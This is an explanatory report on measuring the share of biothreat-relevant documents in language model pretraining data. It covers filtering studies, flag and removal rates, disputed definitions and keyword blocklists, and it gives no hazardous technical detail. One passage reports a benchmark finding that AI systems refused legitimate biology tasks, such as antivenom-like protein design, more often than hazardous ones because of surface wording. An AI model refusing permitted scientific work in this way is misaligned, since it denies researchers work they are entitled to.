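# Estimating How Much Biothreat-Relevant Text Is in Language Model Pretraining Data

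## What a prevalence figure is and why it is hard to get

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing called the pretraining corpus. Some of the documents in the corpus contain biology that could help a person cause an epidemic or build a weapon. A prevalence figure is an estimate of the share of the corpus's documents that meet a stated definition of dangerous or dual-use biology. Dual-use knowledge can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A document that meets the definition is biothreat-relevant.

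Two studies from August 2025 supply much of the public evidence on finding and removing such text. For *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on the whole corpus and others on versions without the documents that a filter had linked to biothreat proxy knowledge, which is publishable biology related to weapons knowledge but short of it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and they still scored lower on proxy knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related papers.

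In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier scored as harmful. The filtering targeted content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of hazardous knowledge, it cut the model's margin over random guessing by about a third.

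Both groups wanted to know what filtering does to a model, so any percentage in their work is a by-product of the filtering, not a deliberate measurement of prevalence.

### What counts as one document

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on DCLM, an English web corpus that its makers had already filtered for quality. Their copy contained 409,935,485 documents, each typically the text of a single web page. It totaled about 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 1,200 per document.

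Other kinds of text also count as documents. For the last phase of pretraining, the same group used annealing data, a smaller, higher-quality mixture of 89 million documents. Half of the tokens again came from web pages. The rest included Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and abstracts, Stack Exchange question-and-answer threads, and short exercises such as translating a sentence into French. Those exercises average under 300 tokens, but a prevalence counted in documents gives each of them the same weight as a web page four times as long.

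### Why developers want the number

Interest in the prevalence figure comes from interest in filtering. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes stringent filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because undoing it often takes far more computing than undoing a safeguard added after training. A developer who adopts filtering has to budget for it.

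The amount of computing required depends on how much text needs a careful look. O'Brien and colleagues first used a blocklist, a list of terms that a computer can search for with very little computing. They passed only the documents with two or more hits to a classifier, a small neural network trained to recognise the target text. They estimated that the whole process, including preparing training examples, took 0.83% of the computing used to train the language model. That share would have been larger if the blocklist had passed on half the corpus. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over the entire corpus, so they used a much smaller model instead.

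Filtering also removes useful biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the model mainly got worse at ordinary chemistry and biology questions. With a prevalence figure, a developer could estimate how much of this damage is avoidable. If one document in a hundred is relevant and the filter removes eight in a hundred, at least seven of those eight are harmless.

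How much that matters is debatable. The removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues printed as samples include an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short and a news item on oil prices. Yet general test scores barely changed, and EleutherAI concluded in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the paper, that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. In the paper itself, O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

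Filters also miss some text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering worked when it caught every Spanish story, but its effect weakened quickly once it missed even a few. Filtering Spanish from a toy corpus is very different from filtering virology from a real one, but the concern still applies because real classifiers also miss documents. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, its classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

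Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used medicine as a stand-in, but found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer sets it to flag more text and gives the model enough pretraining. Flagging more text also removes more harmless text. In either case, a count of the documents a filter caught doesn't show how many it missed. To work that out, the developer needs an estimate of how many there were before filtering.

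### Prevalence, flag rate and removal rate

People use three different percentages to describe how much dangerous biology a corpus contains. Prevalence is the true share of documents that meet the definition. The flag rate is the share that a screen or classifier marks, rightly or wrongly. The removal rate is the share that the developer removes, which may be smaller than the flag rate if a second check clears some flagged documents.

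An invented corpus of 1,000 documents shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that 20 of the documents are relevant and that a screen produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Irrelevant | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The flag rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%. A slower, more careful classifier then reviews the 67 flagged documents and clears 30 of them, including one relevant document by mistake. The developer removes the other 37, a removal rate of 3.7%, and three relevant documents stay in the corpus.

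The table also gives the standard measures of a screen's quality. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of relevant documents that the screen flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that the screen flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, here 95%. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because the same 49 documents enter into both, but a screen that flags only 5% of irrelevant documents can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags.

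One equation ties the flag rate to the rest:

flag rate = (recall × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above, the flag rate is 0.9 × 0.02 plus 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7%. If relevant documents were twenty times rarer, at 0.1% of the corpus, the same screen would still flag about 5.1% of documents, and it would flag 5% if there were no relevant documents at all. Precision would drop from 27% to under 2%. When relevant documents are rare, the flag rate mostly measures false positives.

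Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. Shilov and colleagues cite 44% precision at 98% recall for the EleutherAI screen, but the 44% can't be used to calculate prevalence in the web corpus. O'Brien and colleagues measured it on a test collection in which over a third of the documents were relevant, a higher proportion than anyone would expect of the web. The irrelevant documents were also unusually hard to classify, since many were biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The first difference makes the 44% too high for the real corpus and the second makes it too low, and the paper gives no way to work out their combined effect.

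The gap between flagging and removing is clearest in the annealing data, where the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents and 4.96% were removed after the classifier's review. Neither number is a prevalence. The University of Oxford's press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* in effect treats a removal rate as a prevalence when it describes the filter as removing "only the relevant materials", around 8–9% of the dataset. O'Brien and colleagues themselves wrote that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

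A classifier of this kind gives each document a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a document counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold raises the flag rate but does not change prevalence. In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues report their threshold, 0.939, but not the removal rate, which is the share of documents that scored above it. The removal rate cannot be worked out from the size of the filtered dataset either, because they drew that dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair would train on the same number of examples.

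Other companies publish less. Several developers mention that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that said precisely what it had filtered or how much. OpenAI, for example, has written that it filtered one model's data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such companies disclose little about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns.

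### A rare target, too much text and a disputed definition

Even a developer with full access to the data who wanted to publish the figure would struggle to measure it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models get precise scientific knowledge of this kind from only a small subset of their training documents. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biothreat proxy knowledge, comes with 24,453 papers on the subjects that a model should forget. If each paper appeared once in the DCLM corpus, together they would make up about six in every 100,000 documents, though the true prevalence under any given definition could be well above or below that. A screen with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about four million harmless documents alongside these papers.

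Reading every document would take one person about 3,400 years, at one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year. Reading a random sample is feasible, but if six in 100,000 documents are relevant, a sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain none.

So the two groups checked their filters indirectly. Labelling enough of the real corpus to measure accuracy was too hard, so O'Brien and colleagues argued instead that recall must be high because models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio. This is reasonable evidence that the filter caught most of the material that test covers, but it does not help with counting relevant documents.

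Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. The classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best on these synthetic texts. When they added it to the real filtering as a second check, the combined filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge, and they suggested that real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of flagged text and found that these matched what they meant to remove. This checked the classifier's precision but not its recall, which would have required reading the text it had let pass.

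A prevalence figure also depends on what counts as relevant, and there is no agreement on that. The problem is smaller for models trained on genetic or protein sequences, because sequence databases generally record which organism an entry comes from. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. A category like that is easy to count. Prose has no such label, and the strictness of the rule for relevance can affect the result more than anything else. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025), three levels of keyword filtering removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the same collection of coronavirus research. Many documents are also only partly about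 the subject. One of Rathi and Radford's examples is a web article on hydroponic farming that mentions foodborne illness in passing, and whoever makes the estimate has to decide whether a passage like that makes the whole document relevant.

Researchers have tried to estimate prevalence by counting keywords, sorting documents by web domain and source, asking experts or language models to label samples, and running trained classifiers over the whole corpus.

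## Deciding what counts as a biothreat-relevant document

All of these methods need a rule for deciding which documents are relevant. A harmless page on a hospital's website can serve as an example for comparing the rules in use. It explains to patients how gene therapy treats an inherited eye disease. A surgeon injects a modified virus beneath the retina, and the virus delivers a working copy of the patient's faulty gene to cells there. The virus does not cause disease, and the page contains no laboratory instructions.

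### From any mention of a pathogen to practical help

The widest definition covers any text about pathogens, the microbes and viruses that cause disease. This includes flu advice, veterinary leaflets and most news reports about the COVID-19 pandemic. A keyword search can approximate this definition, but nearly everything it finds will be harmless. A search for "virus" would also wrongly count the hospital page, which a careful reader would exclude because the virus it describes doesn't cause disease.

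A narrower definition borrows the topics of a benchmark, a standard test for models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, divided the questions of WMDP-Bio into six categories:

- dual-use virology
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, including their history
- reverse genetics and easy editing, which covers techniques for reconstructing and altering viruses
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning research that makes existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease
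- viral vector research, on viruses that carry genes into cells
- expanding access, meaning knowledge that makes pathogens easier to obtain

If documents are classified by topic alone, the hospital page counts as viral vector research. The careful reader who excluded it under the widest definition would then have to include it under this narrower one, so the narrower definitions fit only roughly inside the wider ones.

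Li and colleagues describe three levels of hazard: general biology, which a model should keep; expert topics that lead towards weapons knowledge; and weapons knowledge itself. WMDP-Bio tests the middle level as a proxy for the third, on the theory that a model without the middle level will also lack much of what builds on it. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material from the questions and left out some areas of dual-use biology that they did not want to list in public.

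That middle level overlaps with ordinary science. When Li and colleagues trained an existing model to unlearn the hazardous material, its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a standard virology test also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its college biology score barely changed. The unlearning method may have caused part of the virology drop, but O'Brien and colleagues also left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped so much with WMDP-Bio.

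A written policy can make relevance depend on what a document explains, and not just on its topic. Chen and colleagues defined harmful text as content that violates a "constitution", a set of written rules. Because the rules also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the share of documents that violate them would not measure biology alone. The synthetic harmful texts in their test were a language model's answers to WMDP questions, so the test also depended on the benchmark's definition, and the policy influenced it less than one might expect. The hospital page almost certainly complies with the constitution, but Anthropic's post does not reproduce the rules, so outsiders can't check.

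Governments have their own category, dual-use research of concern. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, define it as beneficial life-sciences research whose results people could misuse to cause harm. They trace the idea to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council and argue that it has failed at its main purpose of separating research that needs extra scrutiny from research that doesn't. The category also fits a web corpus poorly because it covers only research. A forum post that repeats a finding from a paper of concern isn't research, and neither is the hospital page.

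The narrowest definition covers only text that would give practical help to an attacker. It is closest to what developers worry about but the hardest to apply, because the labeller has to judge who might read the text, what they already know and what else they could find. Li and colleagues considered much of the laboratory knowledge in WMDP-Bio easy for a low-skilled person to find online, so one more document containing it may not help anyone. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested how AI systems respond to risky biology requests and concluded that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values, with no single correct answer. The hospital page is easy to exclude under this definition because it would not help an attacker.

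The page is biothreat-relevant under the benchmark's topics, might be under the widest definition, and is not under the other three. The web has many pages like it, and the choice of definition determines whether the total includes them.

### How Li and colleagues assembled the paper sets

Researchers who need thousands of labelled documents often use a collection of examples instead of a written definition. For biology, the usual collection is the pair of paper sets that accompanies the WMDP-Bio benchmark, both drawn from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The "forget" set contains 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues used to write the benchmark's questions. The "retain" set contains 66,360 papers on general biology. To build it, they sampled papers across the field, removed any in the forget set, and then used keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics.

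That last step makes any keyword screen that researchers later test on these papers look more accurate than it is. If 50 of 1,000 harmless biology papers mention viral vectors in passing, a screen for that phrase would wrongly flag those 50, a false positive rate of 5%. But if someone first removes those 50 papers, the screen will flag none of the remaining 950, and its measured false positive rate will be zero.

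How much this matters depends on how closely the screen's terms match the ones Li and colleagues used, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the full list is not public. Their own blocklist had 6,178 terms but still did badly on test documents from the WMDP collections, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 98%. These figures and the number of test documents imply that it flagged about 53% of the irrelevant documents. The share would probably be higher among biology papers that had not been screened by keyword.

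O'Brien and colleagues call the papers in both sets "Gold" documents, a label that records which set a paper came from. The conference version of their study describes the papers as expert-labelled. At least two experts from different organisations checked each WMDP question, but Li and colleagues describe no such check for each paper. They count 1,520 biology questions, although the public version has 1,273, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). With either count, the forget set has at least 16 papers for every question. A paper could be there because of one paragraph, and since Li and colleagues do not say which paper led to which question, nobody else can find out why it was included.

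A classifier that matched every gold label would have learned to tell the two sets of papers apart, but an expert might divide the same papers differently. Both sets contain only scientific papers, so they include no examples of how to label other documents, such as a hospital's page for patients. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that relevant knowledge could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions.

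### Borderline documents

COVID-19 produces the most obvious borderline cases. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label their web documents, and they told it to treat borderline text as relevant and to lean towards relevant for technical text about COVID. This caution is sensible when building a filter, but it raises an estimate of prevalence, especially in a corpus that covers the pandemic years and so contains a lot of COVID text.

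Scientists also needed much of that text to respond to the disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that a recent proposal to restrict risky biological data might have covered much of the early research on the virus. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes rapid sharing as vital to controlling outbreaks, but also says it creates new difficulties in managing dual-use risks. Labellers who can only answer yes or no can't record that a document is both useful for outbreak response and potentially dangerous.

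Vaccines and gene therapy raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that viral vector research has major medical benefits, but they included it because they thought wide public access to the details would bring little value and could do harm. A gene therapy researcher could reasonably weigh this differently. The category supplies 345 of the 1,520 questions, nearly a quarter, so dropping it would substantially change the benchmark's definition. The effect on a document count could be larger or smaller, because the number of questions on a topic doesn't depend on how much people write about it.

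Medical vocabulary can also make harmless text look dangerous. Wintermute and colleagues wrote a task that involves designing small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenom, and expected the word "toxin" to set off some safety filters. Their benchmark has 61 legitimate tasks of this kind, adapted from published research, and 46 invented ones that conceal a real hazard. Across 16 combinations of AI model and software, the systems that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the legitimate ones (a correlation of 0.91), and nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to surface wording. They studied requests rather than document labelling, but a labeller in a hurry could also judge a document by its surface wording.

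Whether news and history count as relevant depends heavily on the definition. The bioweapons category of WMDP-Bio includes publicly available history, so a magazine feature on a Cold War weapons programme would be relevant by topic. It would not be dual-use research, and it would probably give no practical help. Popular science is often even less like the material a filter is meant to catch. One document that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed includes an article ranking the world's deadliest viruses, written for general readers during an Ebola outbreak.

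The last kind of borderline case is hard for any definition that applies to one document at a time. Suppose one web page lists the ingredients of a cake, another gives the oven temperature and a third gives the baking time. None of them is a recipe, but a model trained on all three might be able to write one. Li and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote their cybersecurity questions, which test knowledge of the separate components of an attack. There is no good way to handle such documents in a prevalence estimate. Counting every possible component would include much of ordinary laboratory biology. If the estimate leaves them all out, it could be zero for a corpus from which a model can still learn the whole process.

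### Why researchers redact their criteria

A published list of criteria would settle some of these cases, but papers usually leave out the most useful parts. O'Brien and colleagues print the prompts they used to build their blocklist and label documents, but black out the criteria for relevance. Readers can see only that a document counts as relevant if it meets any one of them. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest.

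A precise account of what makes a text dangerous would help an attacker know what to look for. Li and colleagues built their benchmark from knowledge closely related to sensitive information, because publishing a collection of the sensitive information would help attackers.

Withholding the criteria makes replication harder, though. Suppose one group finds 5% of its corpus relevant and a second group, using its own criteria, finds 2% of another corpus relevant. If neither can see the other's criteria, they can't tell whether the corpora differ or only the definitions. Outsiders also can't distinguish a filter's errors from its intended behaviour. If a filter removed the hospital page, that might be a false positive, or the criteria might cover all writing on viral vectors. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, data and models, so others can study what the filter does, but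 they can't give the same instructions to new labellers.

Showing the criteria only to trusted researchers would help, and the forget set is already shared this way, with people who register for it. But someone has to decide whom to trust. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes how a US advisory board first recommended withholding details of two influenza papers from everyone without a proven need to know. No authority was able and willing to decide who qualified, and the board later supported publication of revised versions. US policy did not help, because a 1985 directive left fundamental research either open or classified, with nothing in between, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. AI developers are freer to share their criteria selectively, but they would still have to decide who should see them.

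### How rare dual-use research is within biology

Under the narrower definitions, prevalence depends partly on how much dual-use research biologists publish. The available surveys give only indirect evidence of this. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences sent a survey to 400 randomly chosen life-sciences journals, and 155 replied. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a survey of staff at US institutions about whether their workplace conducted what they considered dual-use research of concern.

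| What the survey counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journals with a written dual-use policy | about 12 of 155 | 7.7% |
| Journals that had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years | about 9 of 155 | 5.8% |
| Staff of public institutions reporting such research | 89 of 209 | 42.6% |
| Staff of private non-profit institutions reporting it | 25 of 92 | 27.2% |
| Staff of private for-profit institutions reporting it | 9 of 49 | 18.4% |

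In total, 123 of the 350 staff (35%) said that their workplace did such research, while 6% of journals recalled reviewing any. Both results can be true, because a large university needs only one such project for its staff to answer yes, and several respondents may work at the same place. Neither survey measured the share of papers that report such research.

The journal survey did not collect the numbers needed to calculate a rate per manuscript. If each of the 155 journals handled 500 manuscripts a year, they would have handled 387,500 in five years. One dual-use manuscript at each of the nine journals would then make the rate about two in 100,000, while 20 at each would make it about five in 10,000. The survey results are consistent with both rates. Editors may also miss cases, since one had reviewed dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term.

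Records from other stages of research don't fill the gap. Three large British funders began reviewing grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found little public explanation of how anyone carried out such assessments. Rejections are a poor guide too, because journals hardly ever turn down a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, as *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* observes. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* recounts that the best-known disputed papers were all eventually published, so they are part of the public literature from which developers build corpora, along with any news and commentary about the disputes.

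### Grading biological data by risk

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, instead of a single line between safe and dangerous. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would apply only to a narrow band of data that makes misuse materially easier. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

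The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which introduces a podcast interview with one of the proposal's authors, puts that band at an estimated 1% of data. This is not a reliable measure of prevalence in language model pretraining data, because it is a podcast's summary of an estimate and it describes biological datasets, such as the genetic sequences used to train specialised models. A web corpus consists mostly of prose on other subjects, so its share of relevant documents could be far from 1%.

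The scale itself would be useful for text. A study that reported the share of documents at each level would let readers apply a wide or a narrow definition to the same results and see how many documents are near the boundary. But assigning the levels would be difficult. In a conversation published by Lawfare, the people who proposed the scale discussed the challenge of classifying data by the capabilities it could give a model instead of by pathogen. A labeller can look up which organism a document describes, but has to predict what a model would be able to do after training on it.

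## Counting keywords

The least resource-intensive way to look for biothreat-relevant text is to search the corpus for telltale terms and count the documents that contain them. A search for text about beekeeping can show how this works.

Someone chooses the terms, perhaps "hive", "brood", "smoker" and "queen bee". A program then normalises the text, removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters and web formatting, and searches it for matches. Whoever sets up the search has to decide whether "hive" should match the end of "archive", and whether "queen bee" should match "queen honey bee". Finally, the program applies a rule to the matches, or hits, in each document and counts the documents that meet it.

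The choice of rule matters a lot. The table applies three rules to four invented documents:

| Document | Words | Hits | Any hit | Two or more hits | At least 5 hits per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for honey | 100 | 1 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Beekeeping lesson | 1,000 | 12 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Novel with a beekeeper in it | 80,000 | 40 | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
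| Farming manual with a chapter on bees | 60,000 | 150 | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |

Requiring two hits removes the advertisement but not the novel, because a long document has more chances to include any given word. Dividing the hit count by document length removes the novel, but it also removes the farming manual, whose chapter on bees might teach more than the short lesson. "Two or more hits" is also ambiguous, since it could mean two different terms or the same term twice.

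### Official lists and terms taken from papers

A researcher could search the pretraining data for the entries on lists that governments already publish. The US government has a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer it regulates. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, has similar lists. The lists are short and public, so a second researcher could repeat the search exactly and dispute individual entries.

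But governments wrote these lists to control materials, so the biological entries are organisms and toxins, not methods. A search for the entries would flag a farming newspaper's report of an outbreak in cattle and miss a page that explains a laboratory technique without mentioning a listed organism. This is a serious gap for the WMDP-Bio definition, since several of its topics are mostly about techniques. The lists also use formal names, while most people use common ones. Adding common names would help, but it would also add false positives, such as reviews of the band Anthrax.

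None of the four keyword studies discussed here reports taking its terms from either list. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* comes closest, with lists that draw on guidance from the World Health Organization, a US advisory board and a group of companies that make DNA to order. Developers who keep their filters private may be using the official lists.

The alternative is to extract terms from papers already labelled as relevant. This produces thousands of terms, including techniques, reagents and cell lines that no export-control list would contain, but many of the terms are also common in harmless biology. A search based on official lists probably wouldn't flag the hospital page about gene therapy, because the modified virus it describes doesn't cause disease. But a search based on extracted terms might flag a technical paper about the same treatment. In a random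 sample of 100 terms from the EleutherAI–AISI blocklist, at least three are names for the type of modified virus that gene therapists use.

### How the EleutherAI–AISI blocklist works

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Their main text lists 24,453 papers, which is the whole set, but their appendix lists 15,231, which is the portion they used for training. The appendix is more detailed and probably correct, since building the list from every paper would have left none for a fair test.

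The researchers gave each paper to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and prompted it to list specialised scientific terms that rarely appear in other writing. The prompt excluded everyday words and words that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus". They then used the same model to classify each term separately as relevant to biological risk or not.

They also compared how often each term appeared in the forget-set papers and in papers on general biology. After trying several cut-offs on a separate set of documents, they kept terms for which they describe the forget-set papers as making up at least 40% of occurrences. For example, a term found in 40 forget-set papers and 60 general papers stays on the list. Their formal definition is slightly different because it divides the forget-set figure by the general figure instead of by the total. A term in 40 forget-set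 papers and 100 general papers would then also score 0.4, although the forget set accounts for only 29% of the total.

Even the stricter reading is lenient. The training data had three to four general papers for every forget-set paper, so a term that was equally common in both would already have a share of 20% to 25%. A term therefore only had to be two or three times as common in the forget set to stay. The rule also does little to remove very rare terms, because a term that appears in one forget-set paper and nowhere else has a share of 100%. Since O'Brien and colleagues calculated the shares from scientific papers, the shares don't show how people use the same terms on the web.

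The final list had 6,178 terms. The random sample includes groups of viruses, immune-system molecules, laboratory cell lines, branded laboratory kits and an approved HIV drug. It also includes "bioinformatics", the use of computers to analyse biological data, which does not seem to indicate danger, and "coronaviruses", apparently because the instructions excluded only the singular. Another term is an immune disorder's name with a letter missing, so it can only match documents with the same misspelling.

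#### The hit rate

When O'Brien and colleagues ran the blocklist over their DCLM corpus, it flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million. It's not entirely clear how many terms a document had to contain to be flagged. In one sentence they describe the rule as "two or more" terms, and in the next they say that documents without "more than two" needed no further action. The conference version of the paper repeats both descriptions. It also has a diagram in which a single sentence telling people to cover their coughs triggers the blocklist, though the only obvious hit is "pathogens".

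The difference could be important because documents with few hits usually outnumber documents with many, so those with exactly two might make up a large part of the 34.5 million. The code that O'Brien and colleagues released should show which rule they used, but anyone who relies on the paper alone could build a different screen and get a different hit rate.

#### The tests

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on labelled documents twice:

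| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, rewritten papers and other texts from the WMDP collections | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The test was easy, so the excellent recall may not hold for other documents. Three quarters of the relevant documents in the first test were papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams, to make the collection more varied. The model was instructed to keep all the technical terminology in the articles and lectures, which makes them easy to find with a list of technical terms. The list might do much worse on real lectures, where a speaker may use a nickname for a virus or point to a slide instead of saying its name.

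The second test doesn't measure the blocklist's recall on web documents, because the blocklist had already flagged every web document in it. The published percentages confirm this, since they work out only if the blocklist flagged all 7,664 of them. The small rise in recall is therefore not evidence of how well the blocklist works on the web, where its recall is unknown.

The same documents are much more useful for estimating precision. O'Brien and colleagues' training and test data included about 75,000 flagged web documents, and Llama labelled about 8,500 of them relevant. This gives a precision of 11%, far below either figure in the table. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the DCLM corpus. If these documents were typical of everything it flagged, just under 1% of the corpus was both flagged and relevant by Llama's labels. The labels may be wrong, and Llama's instructions favoured calling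 borderline documents relevant.

By Llama's labels, about 30 million of the flagged documents were irrelevant, so the true prevalence could be higher than 8.42% only if the blocklist missed more than 30 million relevant ones. That seems very unlikely under a definition as technical as WMDP-Bio's, although O'Brien and colleagues did not label a sample of the unflagged documents to check.

### Density scores, stricter lists and raw counts

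Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compiled a list of named entities connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each document by the density of these names, measured as hits per unit of length. This took the least compute of their methods. Scoring by density helps stop long documents from dominating, but it can exaggerate the importance of very short ones. A 20-word dictionary entry that names one listed substance has a density of 5%, while a 5,000-word technical report that names listed substances ten times has a density of 0.2%.

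There is little public evidence of how well the score worked. Chen and colleagues left it out of their accuracy test because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text. They tried flagging documents that either the name list or their main classifier picked out, but this was not consistently better than using the classifier alone. They suggest that the classifier already caught much of the text containing the listed names. That is plausible, but they judged the combination by how the trained models performed, which only indirectly measures what the list adds. Their post does not give the size of the list, where the names came from or what share of documents it flagged, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

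*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* filtered CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, using three keyword lists: a compact list meant to be precise, a list of biosafety terms chosen by people, and a comprehensive list that combined terms from several sources. For each list, a match anywhere in a record's text led to redaction or removal. The study does not report how many terms each list had.

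The same lists also served as part of a guard that blocked risky requests to a language model. The guard accepted near-matches in spelling as well as exact ones, and the researchers tested it on 30 harmful and 30 safe requests:

| List | CORD-19 records removed | Harmful requests blocked | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0.46% | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Chosen by people | 20.87% | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
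| Comprehensive | 70.40% | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The comprehensive list blocked four more harmful requests and eleven more safe ones than the middle list. This small test used requests rather than articles, but it suggests that many of the extra records the comprehensive list removed were harmless. The study describes its lists as virus-related, and almost every article in CORD-19 is about a virus, so even a slightly general term could match most of the collection. The same list would probably remove a much smaller share of a general web corpus. Without labels for the articles, there is no way to tell which of the three percentages is closest to the prevalence.

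A different approach is to build an index, like the one at the back of a book. A program records which documents contain each word, and can then answer new searches without rereading the whole corpus. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open language model developed in Switzerland. The indexing took less than 0.1% of the computing used to train the model. Their program removed web formatting, split the text into words, converted everything to lower case and replaced accented letters with plain ones. For phrase searches, a setting controlled how many other words could appear between the words of the phrase.

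An index like this would suit prevalence work well, because a researcher could drop a bad term and count again. But Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched only for offensive language and 17 chemical names, with no biological terms. They also reported raw occurrences instead of prevalence, arguing that what a model memorises depends on how many times a piece of information occurs, not on its share of the corpus. That may be right, but raw counts alone don't give readers the denominator they need to calculate prevalence.

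Multiplying the time it took to build the largest English part of the index by the indexing speed gives a rough total of 5.3 billion documents. The chemical names had 2.96 million hits in English. If every hit was in a separate document, about 0.06% of English documents contained at least one of the names. The unit is uncertain, however, because the methods section describes the figures as occurrences and the results section describes them as documents. A page that mentions a chemical ten times could therefore count as ten hits or as one.

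Most of those hits were probably harmless too. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that a few common, widely known compounds had by far the highest counts, and that most mentions of them would have nothing to do with weapons. A total for the whole list therefore mainly measures how often people write about ordinary chemistry.

### Where the errors come from

Ambiguous words cause many of the false positives. One document that O'Brien and colleagues removed from their annealing data is a programmer's question about how to stop people from reverse engineering .NET software. The printed text contains no biology. It may have matched a term like NET, which immunologists use for a web of DNA that some white blood cells release, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report which terms matched.

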